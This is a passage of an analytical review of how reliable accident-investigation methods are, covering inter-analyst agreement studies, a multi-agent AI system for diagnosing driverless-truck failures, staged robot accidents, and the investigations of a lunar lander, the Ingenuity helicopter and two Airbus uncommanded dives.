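Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, asked 30 safety practitioners and researchers to analyse the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They used AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches factors to a network of tasks. They had training and a practice session in each method, then an hour to work alone. Four weeks later they repeated the whole process.

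The main measure was the hit rate, the share of one analysis's choices that also appear in the other. Hulme and colleagues considered a hit rate above 80% acceptable. The first column of figures below gives averages for all 30 people, and the second gives medians for ten of the more experienced ones.

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place factors on levels | 76% | 57% |
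| AcciMap: draw links between factors | 36% | 27% |
| STAMP-CAST: match factors to controls and feedback | 66% | 61% |
| STAMP-CAST: classify the failure | 43% | 56% |
| AcciNet: match factors to tasks | 54% | 49% |
| AcciNet: classify the factor | 56% | 44% |

No task reached 80%. The lowest figures are for AcciMap's links, which show what caused what. Only four of the 30 analysts reproduced at least 60% of their own links after a month.

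Agreement between different analysts, measured by a correlation that combines all their choices, was 0.49 with STAMP-CAST, 0.34 with AcciNet and 0.31 with AcciMap, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hulme and colleagues therefore suggest STAMP-CAST for people who work alone or in small teams. But the comparison was not quite even. Participants using STAMP-CAST had 17 factors to place on a finished control diagram, while those using AcciMap had 37. The shorter list may have helped, but the diagram alone does not explain the difference, because AcciNet also came with a finished one.

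The study's count of 360 comparisons also overstates its evidence. Ninety compare a person with themselves, and the other 270 count each pair of analysts twice, once in each direction. The ten analysts form only 45 different pairs for each method. Most participants also rated their own knowledge of each method as low before the training.

A bigger limitation for attribution is that the researchers gave the analysts the list of factors. The analysts didn't have to read a log, notice an odd signal or decide whether the sensor or the software was at fault. They would probably have agreed less if they had needed to find the factors themselves.

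### The Sewol ferry and a hospital comparison

In *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (2018), Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, in which the analysts chose their own causal factors. Two of the studies used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The causal factors in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap studies by 38%. The overlap was as low as 8% between studies that used different methods.

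The 65% and 38% figures each describe a single pair of studies, so the gap between them could come from the people who did the studies as much as from the methods. The gap is in the same direction as the result from Hulme and colleagues. The 8% is harder to dismiss, because someone who read one STAMP study and one AcciMap study could have found almost entirely different lists of causes for the same sinking. Neither list need be wrong, since a method for finding failures of control will turn up different causes from one for finding influences between levels of an organisation.

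The overlap between methods, which Filho and colleagues call "validity", is another measure of agreement. Despite the name, it doesn't show that the findings are correct, because two methods could overlap completely and both miss the real cause.

Hulme and colleagues also summarise a study in which three teams applied AcciMap in healthcare. The teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links, so at least 16 of the third team's links had no counterpart in the first team's analysis. The teams agreed better about factors close to the physical events than about those higher in the organisation. This is mildly encouraging for investigators asking whether a sensor failed, since that question concerns factors close to the physical events.

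### The HFACS trial

The largest of these trials had the best result. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops. Each person classified 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 categories, and did so again two weeks later. The scheme was reliable as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with slightly higher agreement between one person's two attempts than between different people.

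The task was narrower than an investigation, because participants only had to sort the 95 factors that somebody had already extracted from accident reports. They also did this immediately after the training, when the definitions were fresh. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015), a review, found that reliability was higher with more training and when users kept to the original scheme. An organisation that adds its own categories for drones or robots should therefore expect to lose some agreement, at least until it has trained people to use them.

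### Twelve failures of driverless trucks

Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless trucks in mines and quarries. When one fails, the company's engineers often start with a short ticket from someone in the field and several gigabytes of recorded data. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which several AI agents investigate the same failure separately. In early experiments, a single agent had tended to adopt whatever cause the reporter suggested, or to stop at the first plausible explanation.

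The system works in five steps:

1. An agent divides the ticket into what the reporter observed and what the reporter thinks caused it.
2. The system searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error. The time on the ticket can be several minutes late.
3. Ordinary software picks out unusual signals and events around that time. A language model condenses them into a timeline and a summary of the state of each subsystem.
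4. Four agents study this material in separate sessions. One builds a fault tree. Another asks a chain of "why" questions and compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. A third traces the code, and the fourth looks for recent code changes. If the ticket contained a theory, a fifth agent receives it and looks for evidence for and against it. The other four never see it.
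5. The system merges explanations that describe the same mechanism. It ranks them by a separate model's ratings and by how many agents reached each one.

The agents must list at least one piece of evidence against each explanation or state that they found none. They must also check that each explanation fits the physical scene, for example by working out whether an obstacle was within range of the truck's sensors.

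Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 incidents that engineers had already solved. They gave it the code as it stood just before the fix and hid everything that came after. For comparison, they gave the same cases to a single agent with the same language model and tools. The system and the agent each produced three ranked explanations with the code involved.

| Result in 12 incidents | Separate agents | Single agent |
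|---|---|---|
| Faulty module among the three explanations | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file among the three explanations | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function among the three explanations | 6 | 4 |
| Faulty file in the first explanation | 8 | 6 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The separate agents did better on every measure except cost, but the evidence that they are better is weak. In eight of the 12 incidents, both approaches found the faulty file or both missed it. Of the other four, the separate agents found it in three and the single agent in one. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen more than 60% of the time. Seegers and colleagues say the gap may reflect variation from run to run.

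All 12 incidents also had a known fix in the software, so the test doesn't show what the agents would do with a worn sensor or a false signal. A system built to return code locations might well return one even when the cause is elsewhere.

### Nine accepted explanations or four

An agent can find the right file without explaining the failure, so two engineers from Volvo's driving-software team rated the explanations from the separate agents. They scored them independently from 1 to 5 and could see the actual fix. A score of 4 or more meant that an engineer who followed the explanation would put the fix in the right place.

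One expert accepted at least one explanation for 9 of the 12 incidents, and the other did so for 4. The two gave the same score to 31% of the explanations. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.33, well below the usual standard.

The second expert was stricter, accepting explanations in four incidents, all of which were among the nine where the first expert did. They therefore agreed about as much as they could have with such different standards. When they judged only whether an explanation named the right subsystem, they agreed in eight incidents.

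These two experts already knew what had gone wrong with the truck and disagreed only about whether a paragraph of text described it well enough. Investigators of an unsolved crash can disagree about both the cause and how well it is described. If Seegers and colleagues had hired only one of the experts, they would have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%, with no hint that the other figure was possible.

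Two language models rated the same material. One accepted explanations in five incidents. The other accepted them in the same nine incidents as the more generous expert, but its scores matched that expert's for only 28% of the explanations. This second model had also written the explanations, so its acceptance of them is weak evidence that they are correct.

The experts' judgments of the system's explanations did not always match its success in locating the right code. In three incidents the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but both experts rejected all its explanations. In another, where the fix was spread over 17 files, both experts accepted the first explanation although it named none of the right code.

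### The reporter's theory

Six of the 12 tickets contained a theory about the cause. In one, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, where there was a drop it was forbidden to cross, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter saw that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a gap between the switch-on and switch-off points that stops a system from flipping back and forth.

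The theory was right about the mechanism but wrong about where it occurred. The truck's software looked for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. When the truck slightly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the truck's picture of its surroundings. Engineers fixed the problem by adding hysteresis to the switch.

The single agent, which had read the whole ticket, followed the reporter's conclusion. All three of its explanations were about speed control or braking, and none matched the fix. In the other system, the neutral description said the truck had gone too fast but left out the reporter's conclusion. The agent building the fault tree started from the truck's speed and found the switch. No other agent did, and the system ranks explanations higher when several agents share them, so the right answer came third.

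Such theories can still help investigators. In another incident, only the agent that had the reporter's theory produced a correct explanation. Both experts gave that explanation 5 out of 5, and it came second in the ranking. People who work near a machine every day sometimes notice things that are not obvious from the log.

Seegers and colleagues found only one incident in which a bad theory clearly misled the single agent, so their study provides very little data to support hiding theories from most analysts. However, doing so requires only one extra agent on tickets that contain a theory.

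### Early fixation

Failures in cloud computing provide more data on fixation. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six language models. In each, a model received alerts from an online service with one known fault. It had to identify the faulty component and the type of fault, and could give three answers.

A separate model then checked the reasoning in 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of mistake. Four were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one explanation too early, failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and repeating the same reasoning without making progress. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely.

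The link between fixation and wrong answers is an association, and the difficulty of the cases may explain part of it. A model given a hard case with confusing alerts is more likely both to keep its first explanation and to be wrong. To measure the effect of fixation, researchers would have to give the same model the same cases with and without a misleading hint.

The models were also weak by current standards. Riddell and colleagues used only open models small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The best model named the right component and fault among its three answers in 36% of runs on the easier of two services and about 9% on the harder one. A stronger model might fixate less often, though the single agent in the truck study used a much newer model and still accepted what the reporter said about the ramp edge.

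Riddell and colleagues also removed one kind of evidence at a time. Without measurements such as memory use, the models were worse at finding the faulty component, and without text logs they were worse at naming the type of fault. Removing the records of calls between services often improved the results. Those records were long and noisy, and the models gave them too much weight. An investigator who gives a model all the available data could therefore make the diagnosis worse.

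### Agreement through shared errors

Agreement between investigators is good evidence for a cause only if they could easily have made different mistakes. Suppose two investigators each have a 70% chance of identifying the right cause of the drone's crash, and one who is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the other three causes. The table shows how the strength of evidence from their agreement changes as their judgements become less independent.

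| How the two investigators work | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 94% |
| The second copies the first in half the cases | 76% | 78% |
| The second always copies the first | 100% | 70% |

In the first row, the two investigators agree on the right cause in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and on the same wrong cause in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3%. Copying makes them agree more often, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that the cause is right, and by the last row the second investigator's finding adds no evidence.

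Investigators can agree on the wrong cause without copying one another. Two people with the same training may overlook the same possibility, so the training that raises agreement in HFACS does not necessarily raise accuracy. Two people who use the same log are also missing the same data. If reflections and spoofing left identical traces and both investigators assumed that attacks are rare, they would blame reflections every time, even if they worked separately and even when somebody had spoofed the drone.

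The agents in the truck study all ran on the same model and started from the same timeline. Step three selects whatever looks unusual, so a cause that leaves no unusual signal, such as a message that never arrived, could be missing from that timeline. Agents could query the logs themselves, but they would need a reason to look.

In eight of the nine incidents with an accepted explanation, at least two agents had contributed to it. Seegers and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected explanations also had several contributors, so it's unclear how strongly this supports counting votes. The ranking, which uses the votes, put the generous expert's first accepted explanation at the top in 7 of 9 incidents, compared with about 4.7 expected from random order, but it did no better than chance for the stricter expert. Across all 36 explanations, the ranking score had almost no correlation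 with the experts' ratings (0.02), so a higher score does not mean that an explanation is more likely to be right than a lower-scoring one from another incident.

### Staged robot accidents

Investigators' conclusions can be checked for accuracy only if the true cause is known. A British project called RoboTIPS therefore stages robot accidents with volunteers and calls in investigators who have not seen the script. Its approach follows *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), which took three questions from aviation and other industries: what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent it from happening again. The robots carry an "ethical black box" that records sensor readings and internal states.

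The first accident involved a care robot. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the story, in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor of her flat. Her robot is moving back and forth beside her and has not raised the alarm. It has lost its internet connection, and bruises on her legs suggest that a robot hit her. Winfield (2022) describes the staged version, with volunteers playing the injured resident, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and a manager. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, two investigators examined the scene, the witnesses and the robot's data and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident.

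The second case, in 2023, was closer to an attack. A software virus changed the behaviour of a toy robot dog that a girl had become attached to. The team staged only the investigation, because acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical. The investigators found the cause from the witnesses and the recorder.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detail. In the scripted accident, a warehouse worker wearing a powered suit argues with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later the worker is lifting boxes alone when the suit stops responding and a box hits him in the face. The two investigators found with high confidence that the suit had lost all power, as scripted. They could not tell whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The recorder showed no movement of the suit's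 arms at the time, which suggested that he hadn't, but a real, unplanned fault had stopped it from capturing data from the suit's muscle sensors. The investigators had low confidence in that conclusion.

The investigators inferred the power loss from the log, where every value dropped to zero. Winfield and colleagues at first call this evidence unambiguous, but later in the paper they point out that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend logging a "heartbeat", a regular entry that shows the robot is switched on and working. The investigators were right about the power loss, but the log alone did not fully justify their confidence.

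The investigators found the planned cause in all three staged cases, but three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 63%. Each case had only one team, so it is unknown whether a second team would have reached the same conclusions.

### Working practices

The truck study gives some support to separating observations from theories before anyone starts work, and to having one person test the reporter's theory while the others work without it. Investigators of a drone crash could do the same. If a witness saw the drone drift sideways and concluded that it was jammed, most of the team would need to know only that it drifted sideways.

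The rule about evidence against one's own explanation is harder to assess. In one incident, a check on roll angle stopped a truck while it was tipping out its load on a slope. After a remote restart, the truck finished tipping although it was leaning just as far. The reporter suspected the choice of unloading spot. The fifth agent found the real defect while looking for evidence against that theory. Restarting the task created a new roll check, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished tipping before then. But three agents that had never seen the theory found the same defect. Seegers and colleagues did not run the system without the rule, so how much it helps is unknown.

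Keeping the timeline as a separate product has somewhat better support. Each expert judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in 9 of the 12 incidents. Both found it useful even in two incidents where they rejected every explanation. However, they had seen the fix before they rated the timeline, and a timeline is easier to follow for someone who already knows the fix.

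The results favour training human analysts, giving them a structured method, and having a second person repeat at least the causal links. The evidence for STAMP-CAST over AcciMap comes from ten analysts and two pairs of ferry studies. That is enough to prefer STAMP-CAST when there is no other reason to choose, but not enough to discard a good AcciMap analysis.

The exoskeleton investigators were unsure whether to begin with the witnesses or the log. They interviewed the witnesses first and later wished they had read the log beforehand, because they would have asked better questions. But they also saw a danger in starting with the log, which can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. With two investigators, one could start with the log and the other with the witnesses, and each could write down a provisional cause before they compared notes.

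## Investigations in which several explanations fitted

Investigators of a real accident have no script to check their answer against. Four investigations, of a lunar lander, a helicopter on Mars and two Airbus airliners, show how far they can get without one. The airliners had pilots, but both pitched nose-down without any command from the crew, and investigators traced the movement to the flight-control computers. They then had to decide whether the cause was a sensor, hardware, software or the surroundings, much as they would with the delivery drone.

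### A lunar lander with two altitudes

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. It published its analysis, *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), a month later. According to the flight data, the lander descended from about 100 kilometres and slowed to less than a metre a second while upright, as planned. By then its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then presumably fell.

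The lander estimated its altitude using a laser rangefinder, which measured the distance to the ground, and an inertial unit, which tracked the lander's own motion. According to SpaceNews, ispace executives said at a briefing that the two estimates had matched until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land. The rangefinder's reading then rose by three kilometres, and the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on.

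A broken rangefinder could produce a jump like that, but a working one would leave the same residual when the ground drops away. The reading jumped just as the lander passed over a cliff about three kilometres high, which suggests the rangefinder was working. A broken sensor's reading could have jumped anywhere along the route and by any amount, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for the jump to match the cliff in both place and size. The end of the flight supports the same explanation, because the lander would have touched down if its altitude estimate had been right. Instead, it kept descending until its tanks were empty.

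ispace had added the filter on purpose, to protect the lander from a failing sensor. A reset like the one in PX4's estimator, which may eventually accept a sensor it has kept rejecting, might have saved the lander.

The software was unprepared for the cliff because ispace had changed the landing site. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that ispace first chose Lacus Somniorum, a flat plain, and moved the landing to Atlas after finalising the lander's design in early 2021. ispace ran many landing simulations, but says they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route.

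The filter, the cliff and the change of site all pass the counterfactual test, because the lander would probably have kept a correct altitude estimate if any one of them had been absent. ispace names the software as the cause and the change of site as a major contributing factor.

The cliff accounts for about three kilometres of the final error of about five. The other two kilometres probably built up after the software stopped using the rangefinder, because an inertial estimate drifts when nothing corrects it. ispace's announcement does not include a breakdown of the error.

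ispace also investigated its own accident, and a software explanation suited it. It was already preparing two more missions, and its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the hardware needed no changes. Anyone can check the height of the cliff on a map of the Moon, but the flight data came from the company.

### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA designed its Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, for up to five test flights, and it made 72. The last, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, the hop was meant to establish where the helicopter was after an emergency landing on the previous flight.

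NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) investigated the accident with AeroVironment, which had helped design the helicopter. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and started to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the surface and had stopped transmitting. Contact returned the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

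NASA's first public suggestion was that a blade had hit the ground. The Debrief quotes the agency's head, Bill Nelson, as saying that engineers were investigating this possibility. A blade strike would explain the damage, but the investigators also had to explain why the helicopter landed in a way that let a blade touch the ground.

The explanation they consider most likely has five steps:

1. The navigation system measured speed by following pebbles and other marks through a downward-facing camera. Over nearly featureless sand, it had too little to follow.
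2. With poor estimates of its own speed, the helicopter was moving sideways too fast when it touched down.
3. It hit the slope of a sand ripple and abruptly pitched and rolled.
4. The sudden rotation overloaded the spinning blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip, where they were weakest.
5. The damaged rotor vibrated so badly that it tore off the rest of one blade. The motors then drew too much power, and the radio link failed.

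The first step has the best support, because the helicopter reported the loss of features while it was still flying. Photographs provide evidence of the sideways speed and the broken blades, but the steps in between are inferred. The damage seems to fit an overload better than a simple ground strike, which might have damaged some blades more than others.

The timing gives no sign that the Ingenuity helicopter fell. Descending 12 metres at the planned speed of one metre per second takes 12 seconds, and Ingenuity was on the ground within 13. That is consistent with a landing in which sideways speed caused the damage.

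In the first week, Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that contact ended with the helicopter about a metre above the surface, but in the five steps it ends after the impact. At a descent speed of a metre a second, the difference is only one second, and an altitude reading over a steep ripple could easily be a metre out. But if the early figure was right, the radio failed before the blades broke, and the order of the five steps would have to change. The helicopter's electronics were still sending data to the Perseverance rover months later, which is evidence against a lasting electrical failure but not against a brief one.

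Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios were viable with the available data and that this one was the most likely. At a briefing reported by SpaceNews, he gave the root cause as bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes". So it is not known whether the helicopter would have survived the same sideways speed on flat ground.

### One loss blamed on software, the other on terrain

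In both accidents, the vehicle flew over ground that its navigation software was not designed for. Ingenuity's software was designed for flat, pebbly ground, and the lander's for a route without a three-kilometre cliff. Yet ispace attributed the loss of its lander to the software, while JPL attributed the loss of Ingenuity to the terrain.

Both labels are reasonable. ispace was about to fly the same type of lander again and could change the code. Ingenuity had flown 67 more times than planned, so its engineers had little reason to call the original design defective. But anyone counting causes across the two reports would record one software failure and one environmental failure, and that difference comes from what each organisation expected of its machine.

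### The dive of Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Each A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which supply the other computers with data such as airspeed, altitude and orientation. While the plane was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of the units began to send brief wrong values, or spikes. Two minutes later the nose suddenly pitched down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

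The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the case for three years. Its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), examines why the plane dived when it received bad data and why the unit produced that data. The investigators answered only the first question.

The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight-control computers received three values for it, one from each unit, and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the other values, the computers instead used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through, and the computers then responded to a false angle.

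The flight recorder had captured the spikes, so the investigators could match them to the dives. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, this was the only known case of the weakness causing a dive. Airbus then redesigned the calculation.

The investigators also worked out that most of the spikes were numbers sent with the wrong label. The unit sends each value as a 32-bit word, with a label that identifies the quantity and a field that holds the number. On this flight, its processor module occasionally combined the label of one quantity with the number of another, as if it had labelled an altitude as an angle.

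The failure also damaged the evidence. The unit should have stored fault messages in its own memory, but ATSB investigators found none from the flight. It had also sent other computers false fault messages, including some about the heating of the air-data probes. Anyone who believed these messages would have examined the heaters first. The crew had switched the unit off, and when engineers powered it up again, it worked normally and no test reproduced the failure.

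### Three failures near Learmonth

The investigators found two other flights on which a unit of this model had behaved the same way, though neither plane had dived. The table shows all three flights.

| Date | Aircraft | Unit | Distance from naval transmitter | High-energy neutrons per cm² per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2006 | VH-QPA | 4167 | 950 km | 700 |
| 7 October 2008 (Flight 72) | VH-QPA | 4167 | 170 km | 1,000 |
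| 27 December 2008 | VH-QPG | 4122 | 700 km | 1,700 |

The three occurrences had several things in common, each of which suggested a different cause. Both aircraft belonged to Qantas, which might have pointed to its maintenance. The unit was always in the first of the three positions, which suggested the wiring there. All three flights were within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth in Western Australia, which suggested something in the region. Two of the three occurrences involved the same physical unit.

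With only three events, some of these similarities were probably coincidences, so the investigators tested each one. They found nothing unusual in the airline's maintenance or the aircraft's configuration, and the wiring at the first position passed its tests.

An obvious possible cause in the region was a naval communication station near Learmonth that transmits at about a megawatt. It was transmitting during all three occurrences, but this was hardly any evidence that it caused them. It transmits almost continuously, apart from weekly maintenance, so it would almost certainly have been transmitting anyway.

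Measurements gave stronger evidence against the station's signal as the cause. At Flight 72's distance, the signal would have induced a current of about 0.0059 milliamperes in the unit's wiring. The design standard required the unit to withstand 150 milliamperes, about 25,000 times as much. Engineers tested unit 4167 at the station's frequency, with currents far above any it had been exposed to in flight, and saw no effect. The investigators also had the aircraft flown over the station while it was transmitting, and instruments near the units detected no effect. A smaller radio site nearby had been transmitting during the other two occurrences but was off during Flight 72, so it could not explain all three.

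The ATSB did not list a deliberate attack among the possible triggers, but investigators would make much the same checks if they suspected a jammer. They would need to know how strong the signal was at the aircraft, how strong it must be to do harm, whether it affected other equipment on board, and whether it was also present on days when nothing went wrong.

The most informative similarity was that two of the three occurrences involved the same unit. About 8,000 units of the model were in service. If all had been equally prone to the failure, the chance of such a repeat would have been about 3/8,000, or one in 2,700. The investigators concluded that something in the affected units' hardware probably made them susceptible. The two units had similar serial numbers, and some of their components came from the same or adjacent manufacturing batches.

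### Eight possible triggers

Unit 4167 had worked for two years between its failures, so something besides its susceptibility must have triggered them. The ATSB assessed eight possible triggers.

| Possible trigger | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | would have shown up on many other units | very unlikely |
| Corrupted software | software intact after the flights, and reloaded between the two failures of unit 4167 | very unlikely |
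| Hardware fault | nothing found in tests or under the microscope; fault vanished after a restart | very unlikely |
| Heat, vibration and similar stresses | tests beyond the relevant standards caused no failure | very unlikely |
| Interference from the aircraft's own systems | measurements normal, but nobody could recreate the exact conditions | unlikely |
| Interference from cargo or passengers' devices | no suspicious source found | very unlikely |
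| Interference from outside | signals far too weak; no other system affected | very unlikely |
| Particle from space | radiation normal; affected units never tested for it | not enough evidence |

Some of this work was thorough. Engineers shook the unit, ran it under a heat shroud and cycled its temperature for 15 hours. Investigators inspected the cargo and asked passengers which devices they had been using. Passengers reported using at least seven laptops and three mobile phones, all in flight mode. A telecommunications company checked whether a phone on the plane could have reached a base station.

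The last trigger, which engineers call a single event upset, occurs when a neutron hits a memory cell and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Particles from space produce these neutrons when they collide with the upper atmosphere, and the neutrons are about 300 times as common at 40,000 feet as on the ground. An upset usually does no harm, because the computer soon overwrites the wrong value, but it can disrupt a program if the value is important. The affected units lacked the error-correcting memory that the manufacturer built into most units after 2002.

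Radiation levels were normal on all three flights, which removes any special reason to suspect a particle strike but doesn't rule one out, since normal levels still include plenty of neutrons. The same unit was affected twice, which also counts against a strike. The ATSB estimated that one of the unit's memory chips would have an upset about once in 75,000 hours, or 17 years of typical flying, so two hits on the same tiny spot would be extremely unlikely. However, hits on several different spots might have had the same effect, and chips from different batches can differ tenfold in sensitivity.

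Further neutron testing could have helped. In 2005 the manufacturer had bombarded other units of this model with neutrons and produced several kinds of failure, but no spikes. Only one of those runs used the same type of processor module as the affected units, and the neutrons had a limited range of energies. An outside expert advised the ATSB that the best test would be to expose the affected units themselves to neutrons with a broad range of energies. The two manufacturers did not think this worthwhile, partly because common failures might keep shutting the unit down before a rare one could appear. The ATSB describes the test as not practicable, and nobody carried it out.

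Spikes in such a test would have been strong evidence that radiation could cause the failure, but not that it had done so on Flight 72. By the manufacturers' argument, a test without spikes would have shown very little.

The ATSB therefore concluded that it had too little evidence to say whether a particle was involved. *Single Event Upset*, a later article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports a different conclusion, that the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely.

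Airbus changed the calculation so that repeated spikes could no longer cause a dive, and the unit's manufacturer improved its ability to detect faulty transmissions. Both changes work whatever triggers the spikes, so they could be made without knowing the trigger.

### The A320 that dived in clear air

Seventeen years later, on 30 October 2025, another Airbus, JetBlue Flight 1230, pitched down by itself while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The A320, flying from Cancún to Newark, lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These details come from the NTSB's account, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

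The airline's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, says that flight data identified ELAC 2 as the cause. ELAC 2 is one of the plane's elevator aileron computers, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Technicians replaced it, and the aircraft passed its tests, but it would also have passed if the old computer had suffered only a temporary disturbance. The NTSB had the computers examined at Thales, their manufacturer, but its published account doesn't give the results.

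On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Airlines had to change the software or hardware on about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again, in most cases by returning to an earlier version of the ELAC software.

Four explanations have circulated since then: a defective computer, a flaw in the new software, a particle strike, and a problem when control passes from one ELAC to another. Airbus settled on a particle strike by elimination. According to SIDC, engineers tested multiple scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out everything else.

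Space-weather records don't support a solar cause. Strong solar flares can release bursts of high-energy protons, but SIDC notes that no such burst was in progress in late October. It considers a cosmic ray, from outside the solar system, more plausible. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so records of the sun's activity can't confirm or exclude one.

A strong solar storm on 11 and 12 November provided an accidental test. It raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level while thousands of A320s were still flying with the suspect software. SIDC reports no second dive during the storm. But if the peak lasted five hours, it added only about as much exposure as two ordinary days of flying. The failure had happened once since the software came into use, so two more days without a recurrence are very weak evidence.

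### Radiation, software and a change of computer

A particle strike and a software flaw are compatible explanations. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a software engineer who has worked on Airbus landing gear explains how an update can make a computer vulnerable to particles that were always there. Airliners rely mainly on several computers that do the same calculation and outvote any that disagrees. Software can add further protection. For the A380's landing gear, the programmers kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed, so the program could detect and restore a damaged copy.

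Daniels suspects that the new ELAC software added a function that no other computer checked and that lacked this kind of protection. He says this is a guess. If he is right, the particle and the unprotected function were joint causes.

His A380 software also counted every corrupted value it found and stored the count in permanent memory. A similar counter in the A320's computer might have given investigators direct evidence of a particle strike. A BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* notes that neutrons leave no trace of their activity.

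The fourth explanation comes from a short notice by the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. The notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says that the dive lasted four to five seconds and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, passengers suing the two companies allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot fault during such switchovers, and their lawyers point out that the French notice does not mention radiation.

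The notice is not enough to support the lawsuit, because it relays preliminary information from the US authorities about when the dive happened, not what caused it. A particle strike might have disabled one computer and forced the switchover. The claim about a known, fleet-wide fault is so far only an allegation. It would be strong evidence if maintenance records confirmed it, because a particle strike should not keep recurring at the same moment.

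The companies also have a stake in how people describe the cause. Airbus's statement put radiation first. Thales told Reuters that the function depended on software outside its responsibility, according to a message in the System Safety mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. This doesn't make either company wrong, but it is a reason to wait for the independent investigation.

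The official wording has stayed cautious. The NTSB's account mentions a concern about the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) in July, eight months after the event. The directive refers to a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor and still bases this on Airbus's preliminary assessment.

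EASA nevertheless had good reason to act before anyone had established the cause. It warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. Going back to the old software disrupted airlines for a few days, and it would remove the problem whether the new software was vulnerable to radiation or had a bug in its switchover. Because it would work in either case, the lack of further dives since then does not show which explanation was right.

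### Arguing from what is left

In both Airbus cases, investigators listed the possible causes, tested them, and were left with radiation. In one case, the ATSB declined to name radiation as the cause after three years of investigation. Airbus named it within a month in the other, but as a reason for precautions rather than as the finding of an inquiry.

How much elimination proves depends on the tests and on the list. Suppose investigators list five causes that are equally likely at 19% each, and allow 5% for causes that nobody has thought of. Their tests clear four of the five, and they have no test for the last. Let m be the chance that a test clears a cause that is in fact responsible. The probability of the last listed cause is then

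    0.19 / (0.19 + 4 × 0.19 × m + 0.05)

| Chance that a test clears the true cause | Remaining cause | One of the four cleared causes | A cause not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
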